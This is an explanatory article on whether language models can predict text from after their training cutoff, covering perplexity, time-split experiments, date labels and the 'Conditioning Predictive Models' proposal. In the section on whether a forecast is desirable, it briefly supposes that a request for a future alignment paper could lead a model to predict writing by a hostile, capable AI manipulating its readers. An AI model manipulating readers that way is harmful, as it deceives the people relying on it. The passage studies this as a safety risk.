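# Can language models predict text from after their training data? Temporal generalization and models that take a date as input

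## What it means for a language model to predict later text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it. Developers make one by gathering a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusting the program until it predicts that text well. The gathering stops at some date, and people then use the model for months or years on text written after that date. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) call the ability to predict such text temporal generalization. They point out that the field's usual tests don't measure it, because researchers tend to split one collection at random into training and test sets, which then cover the same years.

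Someone can ask a language model for a document dated later than anything in its training text, such as a news report from five years afterward. The model will produce something, because it can always assign probabilities to the next word. It might extend known trends with suitable uncertainty, or it might repeat the recent past under a new date. Telling the two apart depends on how predictions are scored and how the date affects the model's predictions.

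### Loss and perplexity

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training a model receives the true text up to some point and spreads its probability over all the tokens that could come next. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* defines the penalty, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −log p(true next token)

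The loss on a token is zero if the model gave that token probability 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over a huge number of tokens.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, for an average of 2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 2² = 4, and lower values mean better predictions. A model that split its probability evenly between four tokens at every step, including the correct one, would get the same score, so perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at a typical token.

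Now suppose the third token is the name of someone who became prominent after the training text ended, and the model gives it a probability of 1/64 instead of 1/8. That token contributes 6 bits, so the average rises to 3 and perplexity doubles to 8. But a real article has hundreds of tokens, many of them words like "the" and "said", so the same name would barely change the average. A modest rise in overall perplexity can therefore hide a large failure on the few words that convey new information.

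*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses a toy language with three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has perplexity 3 on any text. Another model, which gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, has perplexity 1.89 on "red red red red blue". To extend the example, suppose word use changes and later text reads "blue blue blue blue red". The first model still has perplexity 3, but the second, which learned the old word frequencies, now has perplexity of about 6.6, which is worse than that of the model that learned nothing.

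Perplexity scores are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, and a score is misleadingly low if the test text was in the training data. Lazaridou and colleagues also note that some months have longer documents, which lead to higher perplexity, so a rise from January to December doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become outdated. They therefore use a same-period control, a second model trained on an equal amount of text, some of it from the test period. They test both models on the same articles, and the difference in perplexity measures how much the first model is hurt by lacking text from that period.

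### The training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text, or almost none. Developers usually publish this date. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a training cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on September 1 of that year. The page also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For this model, that date is also June 2026.

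A model's training cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia. It estimates the effective cutoff by testing the model on many monthly versions of the same pages and finding the month whose versions the model predicts best. That month can fall well before the reported cutoff, because a new snapshot of the web contains much old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia pages, and deduplication software misses many near-copies.

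Errors in the other direction, where a model has information from after its stated cutoff, are worse for anyone testing foresight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes some ways this leakage can happen. The developer's date may cover only the main training run, while later feedback from users still shapes the model. The standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation can also contain recent facts. The release date is a safe upper bound on the model's knowledge, provided nobody updates those instructions afterwards. Asking the model for its cutoff is not a reliable check, because its answer can differ from the developer's date. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists January 2025 as the developer's date and April 2024 as the model's own answer.

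If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than its stated cutoff, it has to predict further ahead than the stated date suggests. Leakage can also make a model appear to predict later text that was already in its training data.

### Date of writing and year mentioned

Developers usually train on documents in shuffled order and ignore information about when each was written. An article from 2011 and one from 2018 may arrive side by side, with nothing to mark which is older. The order of training then carries no information about the order of events, and the only clues to a document's date are in its wording: a name, a price, a model of phone. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe the time of collection as a hidden variable that the model has to estimate. Written out for an ideal predictor of undated text, this is a weighted average over possible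 dates *t*:

P(next token | text) = Σₜ P(t | text) × P(next token | text, t)

Predicting well without a date amounts to computing this sum, though nobody programs it into the model. When the text gives few clues about its date, the sum blends the years together. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, whose team is the Cavaliers in some articles and the Lakers in others. A model trained on both without dates may end up with low confidence in either answer.

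A date token supplies the missing variable by stating when a document was written, as in "year: 2018". A model that learns to predict text from both the surrounding words and a date is a time-aware model. With the year fixed, the sum above reduces to a single term. An experimenter can also change the year while keeping the words the same, and can even enter a year beyond the training data.

The input "year: 2035" specifies that the text to predict was written in 2035. A model whose training text ends in 2020 has seen many mentions of that year but, unless there is leakage, no text written in it. Text about a future year reads differently from text written in that year. A 2020 article about a plan to end sales of petrol cars by 2035 uses "will" and "could" often, quotes the ministers of 2020, and argues about whether the target is realistic. An article written in 2035 may not mention the year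 at all. It reports the previous day's events in the past tense and refers, without explanation, to people and products that a reader from 2020 would not recognize.

Even text from the training period seldom includes its own date. In the news collection that Dhingra and colleagues used, about 3.9% of sentences contain a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% contain the year the article was published.

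Even undated text gives a model a rough indication of the present through verb tense. Writers put "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2050 there". Somewhere between those years, "will" becomes more likely than "was", and since all the writers lived before the training cutoff, the switch should fall near it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses this switch as a probe. The probe varies the year mentioned in a sentence to find which year the model treats as the present. When we request a later document, we ask the model to treat a later year as the present.

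### Three ways to answer a request for a later document

Someone could ask a model whose training text ends in December 2018, when Theresa May was the British prime minister, to write a newspaper report about the prime minister dated March 2024. The prime minister in March 2024 was Rishi Sunak, who had been a junior minister in 2018. Hardly anyone in 2018 would have predicted this, so a wrong name cannot by itself count as a failure.

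One possible answer is persistence, which predicts that the future will look like the most recent past. The report still has Theresa May as prime minister, negotiating Britain's exit from the European Union. The measured probability of "Theresa May" stays almost level as the requested year moves from 2019 to 2024 and beyond. Most facts do not change from one year to the next, so for a report dated January 2019, persistence would be close to the best available forecast. If a test contains mostly stable facts, persistence will look like an ability to predict the future.

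Extrapolation predicts the changes that past trends and regularities make likely, with more uncertainty where change is more likely. British prime ministers since 1945 have lasted roughly five years on average. If one in five leaves in any given year, the chance that the same person is still in office five years later is 0.8⁵, or about a third. An extrapolating model would therefore give May about a third of the probability and spread the rest over senior colleagues, opposition leaders and people not yet well known. Its report would probably assume that there had been an election. If a model is extrapolating, its confidence about who is prime minister should fall as the date moves forward, while its confidence that London is the capital should not. Dhingra and colleagues make the same contrast with Alaska, whose capital is unlikely to change in twenty years and whose governor is nearly impossible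 to predict.

That kind of doubt lowers the model's average loss. Suppose the true chance that May is still in office is one third. A model that puts the chance at 95% has an average loss of about 2.9 bits on whether she is still in office, compared with about 0.9 bits for a model that puts it at one third, even if the second model has no idea who her successor is.

Another possibility is the counterfactual present, which is text as someone might write it today but with a later date at the top. In the example, this would be a piece from 2018 that pretends to come from 2024, such as a short story or a columnist's speculation. It may well feature a new prime minister, and may even choose the same name as an extrapolation would, so a single sample is often not enough to tell speculation from extrapolation. The differences are in the style of the text and in how often events appear across many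 samples. A speculative piece tends to explain the intervening years to its readers, which a real newspaper would not do, and "today" may slip back to meaning 2018. Disasters and marvels appear more often than they do in life. A later date would measurably change the genre more than the facts, and the output would resemble 2018 articles about 2024 more closely than ordinary news reports. Uncertainty also need not grow in the right places, because fiction writers choose what to change for effect.

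### Why the difference matters, and what evidence could reveal it

Some researchers hope to get useful work out of a language model by asking it for documents from the future. Hubinger and colleagues consider conditioning a model on something like the Alignment Forum's contents in 2050. The Alignment Forum is a website for research on making AI systems safe, and conditioning means fixing part of the text and letting the model predict the rest. An earlier post, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, suggests simulating a superhuman researcher in the field. If the model extrapolates, the 2050 request might produce ideas that people would otherwise need decades to reach. Under persistence, the model returns current research with a new date on it, and under the counterfactual present, it returns a present-day guess at what future research might sound like.

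Several lines of work bear on which of these happens, though most began with other aims. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents language models trained on Polish text from before 1918, discusses some of them together: studies of how well models perform on text from after their training period, models that take a date as input, and models deliberately given an old training cutoff.

A time split, in which all the training text is older than all the test text, measures how much worse a model predicts later text and which words account for the loss. It usually can't show how the model would respond to a request for a later document, because the model isn't given a date. With date tokens in the input, an experimenter can raise the year step by step and check whether the model becomes less confident about who holds an office while staying confident about which city is a country's capital. However,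 any year past the cutoff is an input that did not appear in training.

Another approach is to train a model directly to predict one year's documents from those of earlier years. If this worked, it would show that a model can learn to extrapolate over the gap covered in training, but not that ordinary training produces this ability.

Vintage models, trained only on text from before a date long past, let researchers test predictions decades ahead without waiting. If a model's training text stops before 1918, for example, they can check its output against the record of the following century. The risk is that a misdated document or a later editor's note can put the answer in the training text. Forecasts from models in everyday use concern events whose outcomes are still unknown, and these models are far more capable than most of the experimental ones. But their developers have also trained them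 to follow instructions and answer questions, so a good forecast may reflect the ability to reason about the future when asked, which is a different skill from writing a document as it would appear in the future.

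## The theory: should a predictor trained on the past predict the future?

A model that forecasts text from after its cutoff and a model that treats every later date as fake can have exactly the same training loss, because all their training text is from before the cutoff. Low training loss therefore doesn't show which of these a model will do when given a later date. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in January 2023 that the models of the time mostly wrote text from a counterfactual present, but thought it quite likely that developers could train models to forecast instead.

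### The "cameras" a model learns to predict

Their argument starts from a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which imagines an AI system trained to predict what a set of cameras will show. The system predicts the camera images, even when they don't show what is happening in the room. If a thief is going to hang a screen in front of the lens, the correct prediction is a picture of the screen. Text reaches a language model through a comparable process. Events happen, people write about some of them online, a crawler copies some of those pages, filters remove many of them, and software splits the rest into tokens. Hubinger and colleagues call this whole process the model's "camera". The model predicts what the process delivers. A prompt works as a partial observation, from which the model predicts what else the camera probably recorded.

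The model's response to a request for a later document then depends on when the camera stops. One camera they describe is "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". If a model has learned to predict that camera, a page headed "2030" can't come from 2030, because the recording ended in 2022. It is most likely a page from 2022 or earlier with a false date, such as a short story or a joke. If the camera is instead whatever appears on these websites, with no end date, a page from 2030 is one that the crawler hasn't reached yet, and predicting it means forecasting. Text from 2015 to 2022 fits both descriptions equally well, so the training data doesn't determine which camera the model learns to predict.

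There are reasons both for and against expecting a predictor trained on the past to predict future text. Suppose the prompt is the title of a paper that fully solves the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A predictor might assign a higher probability to someone having already solved the problem than to a paper from the future having entered the training data. However, the training text comes from many different years, so text from a few years later would not be very improbable. Developers also take a model trained on text up to 2021 and train it further on text from 2022, so real documents sometimes do come from later than most of the training data.

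Hubinger and colleagues add that a model must have some uncertainty about when the collection of its data stopped. Its best estimate seems fairly good, since van Adrichem and colleagues recovered the training cutoffs of 13 models with an average error of 0.85 years by looking at when the models switched from "was" to "will". A year or two of uncertainty about the cutoff might make it plausible that the collected data includes next year's newspaper, but it would do little to make a page from 2050 plausible.

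For safety reasons, Hubinger and colleagues want a model with a fixed, physical account of its camera. A predictor that allows for every conceivable source of its data might treat the data as coming from a simulation, and its predictions would then depend on whoever runs the simulation. This preference doesn't settle the question about dates, because a physical camera can stop in 2022 or keep running.

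### What GPT-3.5 did with future dates

Hubinger and colleagues had only informal evidence, and they say so. They used GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models from 2022 that newer models have since replaced. Even when explicitly told to write from a future year, the models tended to use "today" to mean the real present. Hubinger and colleagues also showed one of the models, text-davinci-002, excerpts from newspaper articles under different dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date.

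The results were inconsistent, and the same article might fail when dated 2050 but pass again when dated 2100. The model also missed easy clues. It accepted a story about Democrats doing well in the midterms dated to an odd-numbered year, when there are no midterms, and a story about snow in New York dated July.

Hubinger and colleagues say they "weakly" believe that GPT-3.5 judged text about the future to be fiction, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. An existing article with a new date is a fake, so a good forecaster should also reject many of them. If a model misses an error as obvious as snow in July, its judgments of articles dated 2050 are weak evidence. Their paper once included an example in which adding a future date seemed to produce a more serious attempt at a hard research question, but they removed it after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

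In a newer experiment, which is cleaner but narrow, Van Adrichem and colleagues told a model with about a billion parameters what year it was, repeating the test for each year from 1900 to 2250. When they asked it for the current year, it gave the stated one in 94.6% of cases. But the year at which it switched from past to future tense matched the stated year in only 1.7% of cases, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. A model like this can give the current year as 2100 and still write "In 2050 there will", using the future tense for a year that should be in the past.

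Larger models did better, but the improvement was uneven. Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, matched the stated year 53.3% of the time, while the 9-billion-parameter version did so 1.1% of the time. The probe tests only one verb after a short opening, so it doesn't show whether the events in a full-length document would amount to a forecast.

### Whether a forecast would be the better answer

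Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about whether a real forecast is desirable, because they see disadvantages either way.

A model limited to the present can only return things that somebody might plausibly write now. It may be capable of better work, but if nobody alive could do the task that well, the most likely document is one in which nobody does. Asking for more than people can do today can also be dangerous. A complete solution to the alignment problem would be so unlikely to appear today that the best explanation might be, for example, that a hostile and very capable AI already exists and wrote the document to manipulate its readers. The model would then predict that AI's writing. A milder possibility is that the model infers a world where alignment research is further along. Developers could also filter out of the training data whatever makes the request implausible, as long as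 the model doesn't start predicting the filter.

A later date makes good research less surprising, but it also makes AI authorship more likely. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, where the players were almost certainly human if it was played in 1990, but at least one was almost certainly a machine if it was played in 2022. With a later requested date, the predicted world may contain more capable AI systems, so a dangerous AI more easily becomes the most likely author.

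Someone who asks for ordinary research notes from next year runs little of either risk, but asking for the finished theory from 2050 means accepting one of them. In both cases it helps to know which kind of prediction the model is making.

### Training in order of time

Hubinger and colleagues propose two ways to make a model predict the future. The simpler one is to train on documents in chronological order instead of shuffling them. At every step, the model has been trained only on text older than the next batch, so it is learning to predict text from its future. After the last batch, a question about the following week is the same sort of task the model was trained on.

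The comparison with a camera is only approximate, however. A system that predicts video receives the earlier frames as input, so over millions of examples it can learn how earlier frames lead to later ones. In time-ordered text training, most of the past affects predictions only through the model's parameters, and each new batch adjusts those parameters to fit the newest text. Between adjustments, a model that isn't given dates makes the same prediction for the same opening words. If a phrase is becoming more common, the model's predictions lag slightly behind the trend. This amounts to a persistence forecast with frequent updates, unless the wording of the documents gives the model enough clues to do better.

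In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models month by month on 114 crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. For comparison, they retrained models from scratch roughly every two years on all the months available by then, with matching amounts of text. They measured each model's excess loss relative to a model trained on the whole period. On months still in the future, the month-by-month models with 3 billion parameters had no visible advantage, with an average excess loss of 0.161 against 0.163 for the retrained ones. On months already past, they did worse (0.072 against −0.003) because training in order had made them forget.

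This differs somewhat from the proposed remedy because only the first batches of each month were forecasts. Each month supplied about a billion tokens, so for most of a month's training, the model had already read some of that month's text.

*Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with 6-billion-parameter models. Training on data in chronological order gave the models more up-to-date facts than training on shuffled data, and tied those facts more precisely to their periods, without harming general language ability. But these are improvements in recall, and a model can recall who held office last month without being able to estimate how long officeholders usually stay in office.

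Hubinger and colleagues raise a different objection themselves. Ordered data with long gaps gives the model very few examples of predicting across a gap, while in data without gaps every example is a forecast over a tiny interval. They reply that if a model robustly predicts a minute ahead, people can probably iterate it to predict much further.

That reply has two limits. First, short steps barely reward a model for learning trends. Suppose a word's share of some slot in a sentence rises steadily from 10% to 12% over a year. A model that is a year out of date still predicts 10%, and loses an extra 0.003 bits on average each time the slot comes up. A model that is one month out of date loses about 0.00002 bits, more than a hundred times less, because for small changes the penalty grows with the square of the error. Trends that matter a great deal over ten years therefore have almost no effect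 on a test of next month's text.

The other limit is that errors build up with each iteration. To reach 2050 in monthly steps, the model has to write a month of text, take it as input, and write the next month, hundreds of times. If each step has a 0.98 probability of keeping some important feature of the world accurate, the probability that it is still accurate after five years is about 0.3. Hubinger and colleagues also warn, elsewhere in the same paper, that a model which reads its own output may start to predict itself instead of the world. Weather forecasters do chain short steps successfully, but they have equations for the atmosphere and start from fresh measurements every day.

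### Labelling every document with its date and source

The other remedy keeps the shuffled order but labels every document with its true date and web address. A user can then ask for a page labeled alignmentforum.org and 2030, and the date doesn't have to appear in the text. A story written in 2021 but set in 2030 would have been labeled 2021 in training, so the label separates the date of writing from the year mentioned.

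Hubinger and colleagues suggest putting these labels at random points in the text, with date and address in random order. An experimenter could then give the model some text and see which dates it predicts as likely. This would be a useful check on text requested for a future date. If a model writes a page for the label "2030" but dates that page to 2022 when the label is removed, the page probably describes a counterfactual present.

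Researchers have already tried the part of the remedy that labels documents by source, though not as a test of forecasting. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the website's name appears in front of each document for the first 90% of training and is left out for the rest, so that the finished model also works without it. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label and found that only web addresses sped up training. Training on 60 billion tokens with addresses gave the same average score on nine tasks as training on 100 billion without them. Dhingra and colleagues had already tried labeling by date, training a version of T5, a Google language model, with a year in front of each text.

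Hubinger and colleagues object that the model may assign some probability to the date label being false. How much this matters depends on how common labelling errors are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to its camera having run on to 2030, in which case one document in 20 would carry that date. If the camera stopped earlier, only a mislabelled document could carry it. If one document in 100,000 has this error, a page labelled 2030 has about an 83% chance of being genuine. If one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 5%.

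So their reply addresses the right quantity. They say developers should commit to using only genuine labels in training and make this as obvious as possible to the model. They also suggest adding more evidence to the prompt until a false label becomes an unlikely explanation. They think false labels in later prompts should do no harm as long as the model has learned only to predict its training data.

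Accurate date labels are hard to get from the web, though. A crawler records when it fetched a page, and the page may be ten years old. Even with perfect labels, the model will never have seen a date after the cutoff, because accurate labelling removes text mislabelled with future dates but can't supply text written on those dates.

The two remedies may work against each other when used together. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models on invented biographies of 25,000 people whose universities, employers and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. Each record began with its year. Models that read the records in shuffled order needed the year, because a person's employer might differ from one record to the next. Models that read them in chronological order hardly used it, because a person's details seldom change between neighbouring records, so the year adds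 almost no information once the person is identified. The chronologically trained models answered well about the latest period and badly about earlier ones.

That is a poor basis for extrapolation, which needs both a memory of how things changed and a date the model can use. Zhao and Zhu also tried a mixture, shuffling the older records and keeping only the recent ones in order. The resulting model answered questions about the past and the present well. They did not test it on questions about the future, and the invented job changes might not have contained much of a trend to learn.

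### What a rise in loss can mean

Some of what happens in a year is news that no forecaster could have known, and it raises even a perfect forecaster's loss. So if a model still predicts later text worse than a same-period control does after one of these remedies, that doesn't necessarily mean it has failed to extrapolate.

A short derivation separates the two. Let p be the probability distribution of text in the future that actually occurs. Nobody knows p in advance, since many futures are possible. Let f be the average of p over all those futures, weighted by how likely each one is given the past. This f is the best possible forecast. Let q be the model's own distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p||q), is the extra average loss from predicting with q when the text follows p:

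KL(p||q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Multiplying and dividing by f(x) inside the logarithm splits this in two:

KL(p||q) = Σₓ p(x) log [p(x) / f(x)] + Σₓ p(x) log [f(x) / q(x)]

Now average over the possible futures, and write E for that average. In the right-hand sum only p varies from one future to another, and its average is f, so the sum becomes KL(f||q). The result is

E[KL(p||q)] = E[KL(p||f)] + KL(f||q)

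E[KL(p||f)] is the unavoidable loss, which comes from news that nobody could have known in advance. KL(f||q) is the avoidable loss, which comes from forecasting worse than the past allowed. The derivation assumes q is fixed before the future occurs, so it doesn't hold if information about the future leaks into q.

In this example, an incumbent has a 50% chance of being replaced by one known rival. The table gives the loss, in bits, for the officeholder's name alone in a later article.

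| Model | Probability given to the incumbent | Loss if the incumbent stays | Loss if the rival wins | Average loss | Avoidable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal forecaster | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rough forecaster | 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Persistence | 95% | 0.07 | 4.32 | 2.20 | 1.20 |
| Has seen the outcome | 99% or 1%, whichever is right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | does not apply |

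The model that has seen the outcome serves as the same-period control. The gap to this control is about 1 bit for the ideal forecaster, even though its forecast is the best possible, and about 2.2 bits for persistence. A researcher who didn't know the true odds couldn't tell from the gap alone how much of it a better forecaster could have avoided. A gap to a same-period control therefore doesn't by itself show a failure to extrapolate.

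Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that models do worse, relative to a same-year control, when predicting text from after their training year than text from before it. Writers can refer to earlier events but not later ones, so unavoidable loss alone could also produce this pattern.

The table also shows why a single outcome proves little. If the incumbent stays, persistence beats the ideal forecaster by 0.93 bits. At these odds, the ideal forecaster's average lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 13 independent cases. Real cases are seldom independent, because one election can replace many officeholders at once.

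Avoidable loss has more than one cause. A model might be able to estimate the odds of who will hold an office in 2030 and still put the old name in a document dated 2030, because it has learned to imitate a collection of text that ends in 2022. One way to check is to ask the same model directly who will hold the office in 2030. If it gives sensible odds in its answer but gives the incumbent 95% in the document, it can forecast but did not use that forecast when predicting the document.

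### Tests that would show extrapolation

Researchers can control for unpredictable news by comparing two predictions made from the same past. Neither prediction uses information about later events, so the unavoidable loss is the same for both in expectation and cancels in the comparison. With a model that takes date labels, a researcher can score the same later text twice, first with the label fixed at the last training year, which gives a persistence forecast, and then with the true year. If the true year lowers the loss on words where past trends point to a change, the model has extrapolated something. The near tie that Li and colleagues found is informative because the unavoidable loss cancels there too, although their models had no date labels and forgetting may have hidden a small gain.

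Persistence, which predicts that the latest value will repeat, is a strong baseline. Thomas and colleagues tested it on benchmark scores, using the past results of 19 models on 12 datasets to predict the next ones. At yearly steps, persistence had about a third less error than averaging all the earlier scores. At monthly steps it had about a fifth less, and every method that explicitly modelled the series over time did better still. Beating the long-run average is therefore not enough to show that a method can foresee change, since persistence also beats it.

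A model is calibrated by horizon if its confidence matches its success rate at each distance into the future. If one holder in five leaves an office each year, as in the example of British prime ministers, a persistence model that always gives the current holder a 95% chance of still being in office is overconfident by 15 points after one year and by 62 points after five. Researchers also have to check stable facts, such as capital cities, because the model may become less certain about everything as the date advances. They can extend the test to the counterfactual present by counting events over many samples. If major wars begin about once in fifty years, but a third of the documents dated five years ahead report one, the model is probably writing fiction rather than forecasting.

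The most direct evidence would be a model predicting changes before they happen. To test this, a researcher uses a model with no leakage and records the probability it gives each possible change before the outcome is known. Correct predictions of scheduled changes, such as the end of a fixed term, mainly show that the model is treating the later date as the present. Predictions of unscheduled changes, such as one technology overtaking another, are better evidence of whether it has carried a trend forward. The test has to include changes that seemed possible but didn't happen, because a model that predicts upheaval everywhere will be right about every upheaval that occurs.

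## Time-split experiments: how much worse models predict later text

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much worse language models predict text from after their training period. Their models were very small by today's standards, but because they trained all of them themselves, they could compare each with a matching control trained on text from the same period as the test text. Most tests of larger models lack that control, so the 2021 results are easier to interpret than many newer ones.

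### The *Mind the Gap* experiment

The team used three collections of dated English text. WMT is a public crawl of news sites from 2007 to 2019. CustomNews is a much larger news collection that goes back to 1969. The third contains abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv from 1986 to 2019. The team set aside 24,000 test documents from each collection, 1,000 for each month of 2018 and 2019.

They then trained two Transformer-XL models per collection, each with 287 million parameters. They trained the time-split model on documents up to September 2017 and used documents from the last three months of that year to adjust its settings. To build the control's training set, they worked backwards from the end of 2019, skipping the test documents, until they had exactly as much text as in the time-split model's training set.

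Both models predicted the same test documents. The measure is relative perplexity, the percentage by which the time-split model's perplexity exceeds the control's on documents from the same month. Comparing the models within each month cancels most of the effect of months with unusually long documents.

| Collection | Perplexity, control | Perplexity, time split | Increase | Extra bits per average document | Share of the control's training text from 2018–2019 |
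|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 49 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 105 | 34.8% |
| arXiv abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 19 | 14.5% |

For WMT, the natural logarithm of 22.45/21.11 is about 0.06, so the time-split model's loss was about 0.06 nats (0.09 bits) per word higher. Over an average article of 551 words, being out of date adds roughly 49 bits, only 2% of the model's total loss of about 2,470 bits. Five names that each added 10 bits would explain the gap, and so would an extra 0.09 bits on every word.

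The size of a gap depends partly on how much of the control's training text comes from the test period, which began in 2018. CustomNews has grown steeply in recent years, so over a third of its control's training text came from that period, against about a sixteenth for WMT. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gaps on CustomNews and arXiv to this growth. The table therefore doesn't show that the news in CustomNews changes faster than the news in WMT.

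The evidence is stronger for the direction of the result than for its size. The gap widened on all three collections as the test months moved further from the training period. The team found the same pattern with earlier pairs of test years, and the gap in German was 15%. They also trained eleven models on equal amounts of text that ended at different dates, from September 2012 to September 2017. Perplexity on the 2018–2019 articles kept rising as the training text got older.

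### Which words cost the most

The model's predictions worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The names it predicted badly included Bolsonaro, who won Brazil's presidency in 2018, and Khashoggi, the journalist murdered that year. Predictions also worsened faster for text about politics and sport than about lifestyle. But the overall decline came mainly from common nouns, which are the most frequent kind of word.

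Lazaridou and colleagues also studied "emerging new words", which they defined as words that occur at least 50 times in the test set and are either absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. They found 287 such words in WMT, with 87,636 mentions in total. Examples include "Novichok", the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in 2018, and "Ardern", the surname of the politician who became prime minister of New Zealand in late 2017.

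The time-split model's perplexity on these words was about 110, five times its overall figure. It depended heavily on what the model had already read:

| Mention within a document | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| First | 695 |
| Second, with the first still in the model's memory | 76 |
| Second, with the first no longer in memory | 2,719 |

Once a word has appeared, the model can copy it from earlier in the article. The last figure comes only from documents long enough for the first mention to have dropped out of the model's memory, so it is not strictly comparable with the others.

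These words are the most visible sign of an outdated model, but they account for at most about half of the 49-bit gap. They appear about 3.7 times per test document, and a perplexity of 110 means about 6.8 bits per mention, or 25 bits per document. They would contribute that much to the gap only if the control had predicted every mention with certainty. The rest has to come from small losses on more ordinary words. Missing names are therefore only part of the problem for someone who wants a model to write about the future, because familiar words also change in how often they appear and which words they appear with.

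The figures for second mentions also matter for such requests. In a perplexity test, the model always reads the true beginning of the article before predicting the next word, so it gradually picks up information about 2018 from a 2018 article. A model asked to write an article dated 2030 reads only the prompt and its own earlier sentences. If it names the wrong president in the first paragraph, it will copy the mistake into later ones. A modest gap on real later articles therefore doesn't guarantee that the model could write plausible ones.

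### Updating the model during the test

The team tried to narrow the gap with dynamic evaluation, in which training continues during the test. The test documents arrive in order of publication. The model predicts some text, the experimenters record its loss, and they then adjust its parameters slightly to reduce the loss on what it has just read:

new parameters = old parameters − α × (gradient of the loss on the text just read)

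Here α is the step size, and the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Each score is computed before the corresponding update, so the model still never trains on text it has yet to predict.

Updating the model on new text lowered its perplexity on WMT from 22.45 to 22.17, closing about a fifth of the gap to the control. On CustomNews, perplexity fell from 21.33 to 20.72, which closed a similar share of the gap. On arXiv abstracts, it fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's 21.38, and the updated model needed only about a week of new abstracts to overtake the control. Some of the arXiv gain may have come from the additional training itself, because the control was not updated.

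Predictions of emerging new words improved far more than the average, with perplexity falling from about 110 to 66. But the updated models became worse at predicting text from before 2018, and the decline was greater for older text.

Updating only 198,000 of the model's parameters worked almost as well overall as updating all of them. That few parameters probably can't store much news, so the overall gain may come largely from broad shifts in which words the model predicts.

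Dynamic evaluation is a good way to keep a model current, but like other training in chronological order, it amounts to persistence with frequent updates. When the task is to predict a document from five years ahead, there are no newer articles to train on.

### What a good forecaster would have scored

Nobody knows how well the best possible predictor, given only text up to September 2017, would have done on the news of 2018 and 2019. We therefore can't tell how much of the 49 bits on WMT comes from unforeseeable events and how much from poor forecasting, the two parts of the loss separated in the previous section.

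Some of the changes in later text were surely unpredictable, while others could have been foreseen. No reader in September 2017 could have expected the word "Novichok" to fill the newspapers the following March. But Ardern was leading her party into an election that month, and a sensible forecaster would have given her a fair chance of becoming prime minister. Other events were already scheduled. Russia was due to host the football World Cup in June 2018, the United States would hold midterm elections that November, and Britain's two-year process for leaving the European Union was due to end in March 2019. A forecaster who knew the month of an article could have raised the probability of the relevant words in advance. The time-split model was not given an article's date, so even perfect knowledge of the schedule would have helped it little.

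The selection of emerging new words adds a further bias, because Lazaridou and colleagues chose words that had become common in 2018 and 2019. The list leaves out words that seemed likely in 2017 to catch on but didn't, so a forecaster who sensibly spread probability over many candidates would score badly on the ones that did. The selection suits the study's aim of showing that models go out of date and finding out where, but it can't show how much of the surprise was avoidable.

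### Why some tasks hardly suffer

The same team tested two kinds of question answering. They wrote 438 questions about who held government posts in 11 countries, such as "Who was the governor in Texas on 5 September 2019?", and asked models whose training text ended in different years from 2012 to 2019. Accuracy fell substantially as the training text got older. They then tested reading comprehension, where the model receives a news article along with the question. Models trained on text up to the end of 2008 and the end of 2009 scored exactly the same on questions about articles from 2009, because the answer was in the article.

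The office-holder questions give the model a date, but they are scored only on its top answer, and a test of extrapolation also needs the probabilities. If one holder in five leaves each year, the person in office in 2015 still has a 41% chance of being there in 2019, which is probably higher than any one rival's chance. A model that just repeats the 2015 holder would then give the same name, and get the same score, as one that makes a well-calibrated forecast.

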